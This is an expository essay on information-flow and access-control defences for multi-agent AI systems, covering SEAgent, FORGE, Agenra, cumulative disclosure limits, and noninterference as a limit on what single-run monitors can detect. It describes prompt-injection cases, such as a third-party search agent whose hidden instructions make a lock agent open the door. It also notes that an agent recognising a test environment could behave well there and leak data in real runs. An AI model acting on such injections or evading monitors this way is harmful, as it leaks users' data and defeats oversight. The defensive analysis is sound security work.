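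Small releases of information can add up. A yes-or-no answer about Omar's pay reveals far less than the record does, but seventeen such answers are enough to find any whole-dollar salary below $131,072, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* notes the same danger in letting a planner keep questioning hidden data, and its modified version of FIDES limits the number of calls.

A short answer can also have large consequences. Zhou and Zhang imagine an agent that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release. The reply is a single bit, so an attacker can't hide an instruction in it, but a false "yes" would still release the draft. The system therefore has to restrict the form of the answer and check that the source has the authority to approve the release.

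If the company often releases the same kind of information, it can let a small conventional program decide what to release, as it could for the median salary. The customer only wanted to know whether Omar was still assigned to its site. A program could read the staffing records and return "yes" or "no" for a named employee and site, and the owner of those records could review the program's code once. The support agent could then send the answer without opening a payroll note.

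## Can a policy judge the whole sequence of calls?

Labels and budgets attach a record to the data. A policy can also record what the requester has done and check that record at the next call. David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed an early policy of this kind, for consultants who advise competing companies, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). A consultant may start with either of two rival banks, but once she has read one bank's files, she may not read the other's.

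Suppose two of the support agent's customers, Alder and Birch, are rival airlines, and a third, Marlow, is a bank. What the agent may read next depends on what it has already read:

| Already read | Alder's tickets | Birch's tickets | Marlow's tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | allow | allow | allow |
| Alder | allow | refuse | allow |
| Birch | refuse | allow | allow |

Write *c*(*o*) for the client that data *o* belongs to, and *H*(*s*) for the set of clients whose data requester *s* has read. The company sorts clients into conflict classes, such as airlines and banks. The rule is then:

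*Allow s to read o only if every client in H(s) is either c(o) itself or in a different conflict class from c(o).*

A fixed pair table can't express this. Whoever writes the table has to either let the agent read both airlines' tickets or decide in advance which airline the agent will serve.

Rules that restrict only reading leave a gap similar to the shared notes problem. One agent could read Alder's tickets and copy something into Marlow's file, where a second agent that works for Birch and Marlow would find it. Brewer and Nash therefore let a requester write to a client's file only if it has read no other client's data, apart from data that no longer reveals which company it describes. This rule is so strict that an agent that has read tickets from both Alder and Marlow can't write to either file, even though the two don't compete.

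A company can clear an agent's context and start again with an empty *H*(*s*), which it cannot do with a consultant. This is safe only if the agent keeps no memory or notes from the earlier work.

### Combinations of three abilities

Simpler rules for agents depend on what an agent can do, regardless of the order of events. In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta" because an attacker can use the untrusted content to tell the agent to send out the private data. The agent in the GitHub demonstration had all three.

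Meta published its "Agents Rule of Two" that October. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it can access private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes inside the company, such as deleting files.

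The payroll agent has two of the three properties, as long as nobody outside can put text into the salary records. The support agent has all three, since it reads customers' tickets, reads internal notes and sends mail. It can't do its job without the tickets. Without the notes, it can answer only from what the customer wrote, and without outbound mail, it can only draft replies for somebody else to send. Removing outbound mail is probably the most practical option. A person would then have seen the draft containing Omar's salary before it reached the customer, though they would still have had to notice the salary.

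Both rules permit some dangerous agents. Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that sorts public bug reports could close all of them because a stranger told it to. Neither rule does much to prevent honest mistakes either. The coding agents that published internal screenshots needed only access to private data and a way to post it publicly.

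### How SEAgent matches paths

A monitor that records events can let an agent keep all three abilities and block only the call that combines them. SEAgent, the system by Ji and colleagues, draws a graph of how information has moved and compares it with a list of forbidden paths before each tool call. The paths depend on labels, and every tool has five:

| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Object the tool acts on | local, external, physical |
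| Action | read, write, execute |
| Sensitivity of the operation | low, moderate, high |
| Integrity of the result | trusted, unfiltered |
| Privacy of the result | general, personal |

Databases have only the last two labels, and agents have only integrity. An agent from an unverified source is "unfiltered".

The graph starts with an arrow from the user to the first agent. When an agent calls a tool, SEAgent adds a node for that call and an arrow from the agent to it. If the tool returns a result, SEAgent adds an arrow back to the agent. It also adds an arrow from a database to any agent that retrieves data from it, and from one agent to another when the first sends the second a message.

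One of the four published rules covers stolen data. Like the others, it has three lines:

| Line | Purpose | In this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | sets the decision: deny the call, allow it or ask the user | deny |
| Path | describes a shape in the graph | a call to some tool, A, then any nodes at all, then a call to the email tool |
| Rule | narrows the match by label | A is highly sensitive and returns personal data |

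Suppose the payroll agent reads Omar's salary through such a tool and messages the support agent, which then tries to email the customer. The graph contains this path:

```
salary tool --> payroll agent --> support agent --> send_email
```

The path matches the rule, so SEAgent blocks the email. It would also block an email that said only "pay run finished", because the rule checks the path and not the email's text.

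In the running example, however, the salary passes through a shared note. The graph has no arrow from the call that writes a note to a later call that reads it, so the path breaks there and the email goes out. The company could label the note-search tool as personal and highly sensitive, but the support agent could then never search the notes and answer a customer in the same task.

The other three rules protect sensitive tools from untrusted influence by blocking certain calls after an agent has read unfiltered external material, retrieved something from an unfiltered database or received a message from an unverified agent. Ji and colleagues demonstrate the last case with a search agent from an outside developer. Its hidden instructions make it ask a smart lock agent to open the front door whenever the user searches the web. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the path from it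 through the lock agent to the unlocking tool matches the rule.

SEAgent clears both the graph and the agents' contexts after each round, which is one user request and everything the agents do to answer it. Ji and colleagues explain that if SEAgent kept both, a web search in one round would make an unrelated request for a photo in the next look like an attack. If it cleared only the graph, a web page could plant the instruction "grant location access on next request", which would stay in the agent's context after SEAgent had deleted the record of where it came from.

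When a request depends on earlier work, a separate model picks the relevant entries from a stored history. That model may copy entries but not rewrite them, and SEAgent restores the entries' arrows along with their text.

### SEAgent's results and assumptions

No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on either security benchmark, InjecAgent or AgentDojo. InjecAgent plants instructions in tool results, and Ji and colleagues added versions that plant them in a database. Against an undefended agent, 7–46% of the tool attacks succeeded, depending on the category, and 50–80% of the database attacks did. On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent.

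The rules block any attack whose path matches one of them, however persuasive its wording, so these zeros mean that the labels and the four rules covered every path the benchmarks used. InjecAgent's data-theft attacks all send the data by email, the tool named in the rule above. A company whose agents can also upload files or post messages would have to extend the rules to those tools.

Ji and colleagues measured false alarms on API-Bank, a set of 214 ordinary tasks that they rewrote as single requests. SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, both of which needed three or more tools. In each case, an agent had looked something up on Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That would stop these false alarms, but it would also give attackers a way in, because anybody can edit Wikipedia.

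SEAgent's memory may reduce correctness more than its rules do. On the original multi-turn version of API-Bank, where SEAgent had to retrieve earlier messages from its history, it averaged 68.3% correctness, compared with 73.0% for the undefended agent. On tasks with two tools, SEAgent scored 50.0% and the undefended agent 74.4%.

For a fourth test, Ji and colleagues switched off SEAgent's labelling and enforcement and used an AWS benchmark in which teams of agents handle travel and mortgage requests. SEAgent met 74.2% of the goals in travel and 63.1% in mortgages, compared with 72.0% and 52.5% for a team without it, and used about a third fewer tokens. The test shows that the memory design can save money on long conversations, but it provides no evidence about security or false alarms.

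SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, so a path that the company forgets to cover stays open. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default. Exceptions also accumulate, because when a rule asks the user for a decision, she can choose to always allow that pattern. This creates a specific rule that SEAgent checks before broader ones, so a broad denial that an administrator adds later won't override it. In Cedar, the denial would take precedence.

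Ji and colleagues also assume that tools come from a trusted supplier, which excludes malicious MCP servers. They further assume that agents exceed their permissions only when hostile input prompts them to. MASDRIFT casts doubt on this, because supervisors there lost users' restrictions without any attacker. SEAgent's rules would still block such a mistake if it happened to follow a forbidden path.

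### Following causes instead of tools

SEAgent's nodes are mostly agents and tools. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor whose nodes are single events, such as a message, a tool call or a result. FORGE links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. This matters when several agents work at once, because an earlier event in the log may have had nothing to do with the call under review.

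Administrators write the policies in Datalog, a database language whose rules derive new facts from known ones. These two rules are in the style of the paper's main example:

```
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first rule marks an event as tainted if it depends on a tainted event. FORGE applies the rule repeatedly, so taint spreads through any number of steps, much as the closure calculation added routes. The second rule blocks an external message if both untrusted content and a secret may have influenced it.

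These are Willison's three conditions again, but FORGE tests them on each message. The support agent can read a ticket and answer it, or read a secret note and write an internal summary. FORGE blocks only an email that depends on both the ticket and the note.

FORGE links a tool's result to the message that requested it. To detect the salary in Omar's note, it would also need a link from when the payroll agent wrote the note to when the support agent read it.

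Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no action the policy denies will run, provided that every relevant action goes through the monitor and the monitor receives accurate facts. But a label such as "this file contains a secret" may be only a guess. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) addresses such cases by assigning probabilities to the starting facts and carrying them through the Datalog derivation.

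On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced the attack success rate to 0.9%, from 14.1% with a defence that only repeats the user's request in the prompt. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%, which is a large loss, though a stricter information-flow policy reduced it to 33.2%.

Rules about sequences can also help agents do their work. In a simulated airline's customer service, FORGE blocked steps such as cancelling a booking without first confirming that the customer was eligible, and told the agent what was wrong. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google completed 81.5% of the tasks on average, up from 74.7% when they had only the written policy. In a retail version, the gain was about one percentage point. For a company mainly worried about procedure, these results are more encouraging than the AgentDojo result, because an agent can often correct a missed step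 but can't make a forbidden email acceptable by retrying.

### Checking the set of tools before work starts

FORGE and SEAgent wait for a dangerous call. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, propose a system that can refuse a set of tools before an agent uses any of them. Their Dynamic Security Control Compositor takes the policy of every tool the session will use and combines them by always choosing the stricter value:

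| Part of the policy | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity level | the highest of any tool |
| Ban on sending data outside | applies if any tool has it |
| Permitted network zones | only those that every tool shares |
| Length of session | the shortest of any tool |

It then rejects the set if, for example, one tool handles confidential data and another can send data out.

Checking tools in pairs would not be enough. Suppose three tools are allowed to run in zones {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Any two of them share a zone, but no zone is open to all three.

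The system keeps checking during the session, because a tool with permission to read confidential files may open only public ones, or may open something more sensitive than expected when its policy was written. It records the highest sensitivity level the agent has encountered so far. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads public documents, looks up product prices and then queries employee salaries. When the agent later tries to upload a file to the cloud, the system blocks the upload and ends the session.

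Schneider and colleagues show that adding a tool can tighten the combined policy but never loosen it, because the policy is combined using maximums, minimums and intersections. This is useful to reviewers, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent can still do its job.

The evaluation doesn't answer that question either. The researchers took a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies and, without having an agent attempt any tasks, counted the combinations of policies that the system would reject. In the default mode, in which every tool needs clearance for the most sensitive data in the session, it rejected 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. A more permissive mode rejected 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These are not attack success rates, and they depend heavily on the catalogue, as the researchers acknowledge.

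In both modes, the email policy was incompatible with every other policy in the catalogue, so the agent in the running example, which reads tickets and answers them by email, could not start.

Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting workflows that hit too many conflicts into shorter chains and checking each chain separately. This is reasonable if the chains are independent. But if the first chain writes a file that the second sends out, the split recreates the original problem, and only a correct label on that file will prevent the leak.

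### Permissions that run out

The systems above mostly remember where information has been. Some restrictions depend on how often something has happened, such as a user's instruction to send a report once. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a policy language for this. Their example is an agent that has to send the public part of a private report to Alice:

1. The agent runs a tool that extracts the public fields. Agenra records which tool produced the result.
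2. The agent looks up Alice in a designated directory. Agenra stores the address as the only permitted recipient.
3. The agent asks to send the extract. Agenra checks the text's origin, the recipient and the number of sends left, then deducts one before the mail tool runs.

If the mail tool fails, Agenra still counts the send as used, because the message may have gone out anyway. An injected instruction to try again therefore has no effect.

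Permissions that run out behave in ways that ordinary permissions don't. Suppose an agent may delete files A and B once each, and the system charges each deletion to the first permission that fits. Somebody then widens the first permission:

| Permissions, in order | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|
| B once; A once | both succeed | the second fails |
| A or B once; A once | deleting B fails | both succeed |

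The new policy breaks the legitimate task and allows a deletion that the old one prevented, even though it looks more permissive. In the bottom row, deleting A uses up the wider permission and leaves no permission to delete B. A test that deletes B first would pass and would not reveal the problem.

Agenra can check such changes in advance. Its core runs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. When Agenra certifies a revision, every sequence of calls that worked before will still work, as long as the tools return the same results. The researchers wrote 51 revisions to test it. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that broke something.

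Shivakumar and colleagues point out that a revision can preserve work and still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sends from one to two preserves every task but also permits a second email. Agenra can search every sequence in a model of the task, up to a chosen length, for forbidden results, but the search time rises steeply with length. For the report task, searching sequences of up to six events took 0.8 seconds, and searching sequences of up to eight took 154 seconds.

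The proofs assume that calls happen one at a time. They don't cover the Python code that translates policies and runs tools, or make up for rules that a policy's author forgot. For instance, the rule about the text's origin only requires the text to come from the extracting tool, so an agent could run that tool on a stranger's text and send Alice the result. Adding a rule about the tool's input would prevent this.

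In live trials with an earlier version of the policy, fixed attacks made an unguarded Qwen agent send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs, and an unguarded Hermes agent in 1 of 20. Agenra stopped all of them, but so did the researchers' hand-written guard. The trials therefore give no reason to expect the verified core to protect better than careful ordinary code. The argument for Agenra is that it keeps policies correct as people revise them.

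### Limits on a running total

A total is also the natural defence against small disclosures that add up, as when the support agent names one engineer in each reply until a customer has the whole staff list. Let *D*ᵢ be the set of engineers named in the *i*th email to that customer, and let *B* be the most that the company is willing to reveal. The policy allows the *n*th email only if

|*D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ ∪ … ∪ *D*ₙ| ≤ *B*.

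With *B* = 3, the agent can mention the same three people any number of times, but it can't add a fourth. The company needs a reliable way to recognise the names, which is much easier if they appear in a separate field than in free text.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested such a limit on an agent that shares calendar information. Each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but the user had consented only to a certain amount in total. They ran the agent 60 times under each of three conditions and counted the runs that exceeded the user's consent:

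| Guard | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the stated purpose | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Limits the total disclosed | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. Checking each action against the purpose had no measurable benefit, presumably because every disclosure served the purpose.

The zero for the cumulative limit is less surprising, since the guard blocks what the test counts. The guard also stopped none of 120 harmless runs, which is more useful to know because it shows that the limit didn't get in the way of ordinary work. Gemma-4's results show that the need for a guard depends on the model, so a company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

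The test covered one agent in one short session. Pandey and colleagues also prove that any monitor that watches a single run will either miss some violations or raise false alarms.

### Parallel agents and separate sessions

A policy that checks a running total can fail if the record behind it leaves out disclosures already in progress. Suppose the company allows three engineers' names per customer, and the support agent has disclosed two. It splits its work between two helpers, and each prepares an email to the customer with a different new name. If both check the total before either sends, both emails pass and the customer ends up with four names.

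Agenra keeps parallel helpers from jointly exceeding a limit by handling one call at a time and deducting from the allowance before the tool runs, so helpers have to wait for each other. FORGE can follow influence between parallel agents, but that doesn't enforce a limit on their total. Before it decides on a call, FORGE waits only for the record of events that may have influenced that call. If two helpers each send an email and neither email influences the other, FORGE could approve one before it has recorded the other. A company that wants to limit totals needs one shared counter that checks the limit and reserves the disclosure in a single step.

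Parallel work can also get around a Chinese Wall. If one helper reads Alder's tickets and another reads Birch's, neither breaks the rule. But a supervising agent that receives both reports has information from both airlines without having opened any tickets. The supervisor's history therefore has to include everything each helper had read by the time it reported.

Resetting what a policy tracks creates a similar problem over a longer period. SEAgent starts a new graph for each request, the compositor's sensitivity level lasts for one session, and Agenra's counts last for one task. These resets keep old activity from blocking new work, but they also let someone spread a forbidden request over several days. For example, a customer could file one ticket a day and learn one engineer's name from each reply without exceeding the limit in any session.

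The remedy is to keep some records per recipient instead of per session. The count of engineers named to a customer should remain after the agent's context is gone, and so should the restriction on a salary that one agent saved in a note for another. The company must then decide how long to keep each record. A limit that never resets will eventually stop the support agent from naming a newly hired engineer to a customer of ten years, while a monthly reset would let a patient customer collect the staff list by the end of the year. Two customers can also compare their answers, and no record of the agents' calls would show this.

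## What do checks on a single run miss?

A complete record of an agent's calls shows what the agent did with the data it had, but some restrictions also depend on what it would have done with different data. Pandey and colleagues describe an example of an assistant that reveals a secret without copying it or exceeding any limit on what it may disclose.

Suppose Dana asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting next week. It may tell her colleagues when she is free but not why she is busy. Slots 10 and 11 are free, and she has something else in another slot. The assistant reads her calendar, works out which slots are free and proposes one of them. The table shows two runs that differ only in why she is busy:

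| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10, 11 | 10, 11 |
| Reason for the busy slot | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

Both proposals name a free slot, and neither mentions the interview. But if the assistant offers slot 11 only when Dana has an interview, a colleague who has noticed the pattern can infer the interview from the offer. A reviewer who sees only run B would miss this leak because the proposal looks ordinary.

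### Noninterference and the limits of a monitor

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a name to the property that the assistant lacks. Take any sequence of commands *w* that people give a system, and delete the commands that came from a group *G*. The group is noninterfering with user *u* if *u* sees the same output either way:

output(*w*, *u*) = output(*w* without *G*'s commands, *u*), for every *w*.

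They preferred noninterference to tracing every potential flow, because tracing produces many routes along which nothing can actually move, as the closure calculation for the pair table did. If the payroll agent's note would read "pay run finished" whatever the salaries were, the salaries don't interfere with the note.

The equation compares two runs, but usually only one of them has happened. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzes monitors, such as firewalls and reference monitors, that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor has no information about future steps or about other runs the program could have produced. It can therefore enforce a policy only if the policy can be checked on each run separately, every violation shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can make the violation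 acceptable. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks messages in the second. The pair table is also a safety property, because any single call it doesn't list is a violation. The Chinese Wall and the limit on engineers' names are safety properties too, but they require a memory of earlier calls. Keeping a counter across sessions amounts to treating them as one long run.

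Information flow is not a safety property, because whether Dana's interview influenced the offer depends on what the assistant would have offered without it. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule, which guarantees that the flow doesn't happen. The ban on "writing down" is one such rule, so it also blocks harmless notes. A strict enough rule can always prevent the leak, though in the extreme case that means blocking everything the program does.

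### Rules that compare runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory of the policies that such monitors can't enforce. They describe a system by the set of runs it can produce. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems. For example, a company may promise that its average response time over all runs is under a second. One slow run doesn't show whether the company has kept the promise, because the average also depends on the other runs.

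A hyperproperty is *k*-safety if *k* finite runs are always enough to demonstrate a violation. Suppose a program has split a password into five shares, all of which are needed to rebuild it, and can reveal one share in each run. An attacker then needs at least five runs to recover the password. Ordinary safety properties, including access control, are the case *k* = 1. Clarkson and Schneider also prove that a *k*-safety policy becomes an ordinary safety property if one runs *k* copies of the system side by side and treats them as a single system.

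Pandey and colleagues write Dana's restriction as a 2-safety policy. For a run *t*, let low(*t*) be the request and other inputs that need no protection, hi(*t*) the sensitive material the agent may read, and obs(*t*) what it discloses. The policy supplies two functions. *D* keeps the part of the sensitive material that may influence the answer, which here is the grid of free and busy slots. α keeps the parts of the disclosure that the policy cares about, such as the slots offered, the recipient and any reason given. The rule is then:

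*For all runs t and t′ of the agent, if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).*

If two runs have the same request and the same permitted information, the agent must disclose the same thing in both. Runs A and B have the same request and the same grid, but the assistant offers different slots in each, so an assistant that can produce both runs breaks the rule.

### Why a single-run monitor can't detect the violation

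The central theorem is that a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this rule. The proof is short:

1. Take any run *t*, and imagine an agent that can produce only that run. The only comparison to make is between *t* and itself. The disclosures are identical, so the agent complies.
2. If the monitor flagged *t*, it would raise a false alarm against that agent. A monitor that never raises false alarms must therefore let *t* through.
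3. This holds for every run, so the monitor never flags anything, including the runs of agents that do break the rule.

An assistant that always prefers slot 11 is harmless, and on the day of the interview it produces exactly run B. A real assistant can produce many different runs, but a monitor that has only run B can't distinguish the harmless assistant from the leaky one. A more intelligent monitor has the same problem, because the proof makes no assumption about how the monitor decides.

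The theorem covers one of the eight classes of authorisation failure that Pandey and colleagues identify. A single-run monitor with enough information can detect six of the classes exactly. It can also catch a seventh, the copying of labelled data, if the company accepts some false alarms.

The theorem also applies only when the policy leaves the agent some choice. If Dana's policy were "offer the earliest free slot", the grid would determine the answer, and ordinary code could check every proposal against the grid. This policy is stricter than the original rule because it also refuses the harmless assistant that prefers slot 11, but Dana probably wouldn't mind. The same approach doesn't work for an agent that replies to a complaint, since nobody can specify the one correct reply in advance.

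A monitor that may sometimes be wrong escapes the theorem altogether. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states how well such a monitor can do. Its balanced accuracy is the average of two figures, the share of leaks it catches and the share of clean runs it lets through. Let *P*₀ and *P*₁ be the probabilities of the various possible runs without and with a leak. Then

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁),

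where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P*₀ and *P*₁ give to the same set of runs. Suppose a clean assistant offers slot 11 in 20% of runs, and a leaky one always offers it when Dana has an interview. The distance is 0.8, so the best possible accuracy is 90%. A monitor reaches this by flagging every offer of slot 11, which catches all the leaks and a fifth of the clean runs. If the clean assistant also offered slot 11 every time, the distance would be zero, and no monitor could do better than a coin toss.

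### What happened when models acted as monitors

Pandey and colleagues used a constraint solver to find the shortest pair of runs that breaks the rule. Each run has three steps, in which the assistant collects the calendar data, reduces it to free slots and reports one. They wrote ten versions of the scenario and gave each to nine language models three times. Each model judged the steps one at a time, and then judged the two runs together:

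| What the model judged | Trials, out of 30, in which it objected |
|---|---|
| The violating runs, step by step | 0 for eight models, 3 for Kimi K2.6 |
| Harmless runs, step by step | 0 for seven models, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 for Kimi K2.6 |
| A message forwarded to an outsider, step by step | 30 for all nine |
| Both violating runs together | 30 for eight models, 17 for Llama 4 Maverick |

All nine models stopped the forwarded message every time, so they did not simply approve everything. Kimi's three objections are weak evidence that it detected anything, because it also objected to a harmless run. Approving each step was correct given the evidence the models had, so this half of the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests the models.

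The last row shows that models can usually recognise the violation when they have both runs. It doesn't show how useful they would be in practice, because Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the same models flagged harmless pairs of runs. The 30 trials also repeat only ten scenarios, so they cover less variety than 30 different scenarios would.

The researchers then built the scheduling task in LangGraph, a popular agent framework, with a guard that checked tool permissions, purpose labels, data origin and user consent. The guard allowed all three steps in both runs, even though the assistant offered different slots in each.

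Pandey and colleagues tested whether a real agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, behaves like this on the scheduling task. They kept the free and busy slots fixed and varied only the hidden reason. They found no violation in 80 trials, which puts the violation rate on this task below 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had indicated a leak, but when they read the raw output, they found that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their program had been counting a word that happened to appear more often in one of them.

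This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one task. A company that relies on it is depending on how that model tends to behave, and checking single runs won't show whether the next model will behave the same way.

### Six defences and what "missed" means

Pandey and colleagues also compared six published defences with their eight classes of failure. The number of classes each covers is:

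| Defence | What it examines | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each tool call | the current action | 0 |
| Task Shield | whether the action fits the user's task | 1 |
| RTBAS | where data came from | 3 |
| CaMeL | data flow, control flow and capabilities | 5 |
| FIDES | confidentiality and integrity labels | 7 |
| SAFEFLOW | labels and the origin of data | 7 |

None of the six covers the scheduling violation, because none of their designs compares two runs. The researchers worked this out from the published designs and didn't run any of the software, so a bug could make an implementation do worse on the other classes. Running the software could not change the result for the scheduling violation much.

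A defence counts as missing a class of violations if it lets them through or if it can stop them only by blocking harmless runs as well. For example, if a system restricts everything an agent writes after reading the reasons in Dana's calendar, and enforces that restriction on every message, it would stop the assistant from revealing the interview but also from sending any other proposal. Such false alarms may be acceptable for an agent that rarely needs to send anything, but they make a scheduling assistant useless.

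### Running the request again

A company that wants fewer false alarms can compare runs. For example, it can audit the agent by giving it the same request many times with different hidden data and checking whether the answers differ. Dong and colleagues did this by changing a customer's income, and found that the product offer stayed the same. An audit can show whether hidden data tends to affect the agent's answers before the company deploys it, but it doesn't block individual messages.

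To stop a message, the company has to make the comparison while the agent works. Xu tested this with assistants that serve several customers at once and may show one customer another's personal data. When an assistant gave an answer, such as a delivery address, the monitor had to decide whether it belonged to the right customer. In the main test, both customers' values were equally plausible, so one run contained no useful evidence. A second run repeated the request after changing the other customer's data. If the answer changed too, the assistant had leaked. The average balanced accuracy was:

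| What the model had | No rule for comparing | With a rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, Xu told the models to imagine the second run and apply the rule to that. This didn't help, because the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. A company therefore can't save money by asking the monitor to imagine the second run instead of running it. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones may need less help with the comparison. But they still can't improve on 50% with one run, because a single run doesn't contain the evidence they need.

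Deciding which differences count is harder. Xu added a second detail to the answers, mentioned in passing, that could also leak. A monitor that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks in the second detail. A monitor set to flag any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the second detail, but it also flagged 75.7% of clean answers, because assistants rarely word an answer the same way twice. The same choice arises with Dana's assistant. If the monitor compares only the slots, the assistant can still reveal her interviews by writing "it's a hectic day" whenever she has one, but if the monitor compares every word, it will flag almost every answer.

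Agents that answer partly at random also require repeated runs. Suppose the assistant offers slot 11 in 50% of runs when Dana has an ordinary meeting and 60% when she has an interview. One pair of runs provides almost no evidence of this difference, because the offers often differ by chance. Xu proves that the number of repetitions needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the difference between the two rates. A difference of one percentage point therefore takes about a hundred times as many runs to detect as a difference of ten. Pandey and colleagues add that no finite number of runs gives certainty.

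Some policies require comparing every run with every earlier one, which is demanding in a different way. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that such a monitor has to store old runs and keep checking them against new ones. A thousand runs make 499,500 pairs. The runs also have to match closely enough for the comparison to be useful, and two versions of Dana's calendar rarely match in everything except the reason given for one entry.

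Two other proposals avoid some of the repetition. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) lets the monitor construct the second run from a function in the policy. For Dana, that function could return the earliest free slot, but somebody has to be able to write it. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) combines observed runs with an analysis of the program's code. It works only as well as that analysis, and a language model's behaviour is much harder to analyse than ordinary code.

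A repeated run must also have no real effects. If the monitor reruns Dana's request with the live mail tool, her colleagues will get two invitations. The company needs a copy of the tools that records calls without carrying them out. The agent shouldn't be able to recognise the copy, because it could then behave well in the comparison and leak data in the real run.

### Answering from permitted data alone

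The remaining option is to prevent the dependence. Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010), run a program once for each security level. With two levels, it works like this:

1. A private copy receives all the inputs, and the system keeps only its private outputs.
2. A public copy receives the public inputs, with harmless default values in place of the secrets. The system keeps only its public outputs.

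The public copy never receives a secret, so no secret can affect what the public sees. Barthe, Crespo and colleagues, in *Secure Multi-Execution through Static Program Transformation* (2012), describe the method as precise, meaning it doesn't change the behavior of a program that was already noninterfering. The method avoids the tradeoff in Schneider's result because it changes how the program runs instead of checking what the program did. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), all known techniques that secure information flow without false alarms depend on running the program more than once.

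Strict noninterference is slightly too strong for Dana, whose free slots come from the same private calendar as the reasons. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Secure Multi-Execution* (2013), extend the method to policies that release chosen information. For an agent, a company can get much the same effect with an ordinary pair table and a small conventional program:

| Requester domain | Calendar details | Free/busy grid | Proposals to colleagues |
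|---|---|---|---|
| Free/busy program | read | write | none |
| Scheduling agent | none | read | write |
| Private assistant | read | read | none |

The free/busy program copies the times into the grid and leaves out the reasons. The scheduling agent reads the grid and proposes a slot. If Dana also wants advice about her interviews, she can ask a private assistant that can read everything but can't write to her colleagues.

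This satisfies the purpose rule. If the scheduling agent's only inputs are the request and the grid, its disclosure is some function *f* of those inputs:

obs(*t*) = *f*(low(*t*), *D*(hi(*t*))).

Two runs with the same request and the same grid therefore disclose the same information. If the agent makes random choices, the offers may differ, but the chance of offering each slot doesn't depend on why Dana is busy. This guarantee comes from the simplest kind of two-sided check, which refuses the agent's request to read the calendar details. The check could not stop the leak once the agent had read them.

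The scheduling agent must have no other way to learn the reasons, such as Dana mentioning the interview in her request or the private assistant saving it in a memory that both agents use. The free/busy program must also be correct, since one that marked interviews as "busy, private" and meetings as "busy" would reveal the interviews in the grid. Both conditions are easier to check than a language model's behavior, because the program is short and the table lists who may read what.

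The design takes little extra computing if Dana needs only the scheduling agent, but using both agents requires a second run. The bigger drawback is losing the help that the hidden information would have provided. An assistant with the full calendar could tell that one busy slot is a lunch Dana would gladly move, or that she will be exhausted after three hours of interviews. An agent with only the grid might report that the team has no time in common. Dana could mark the slots she is willing to move for the agent to use, but her colleagues might also learn something from the marks.

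Some jobs require an output that depends on secret data. If a medical condition prevents an employee from working nights, an agent that plans shifts must take that into account. The company can give the agent the entry "no night shifts" instead of the diagnosis, so it can plan her shifts while learning much less about her. Her colleagues will still see that she never works nights, and they may guess why. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly left such inferences from permitted information outside their theory.
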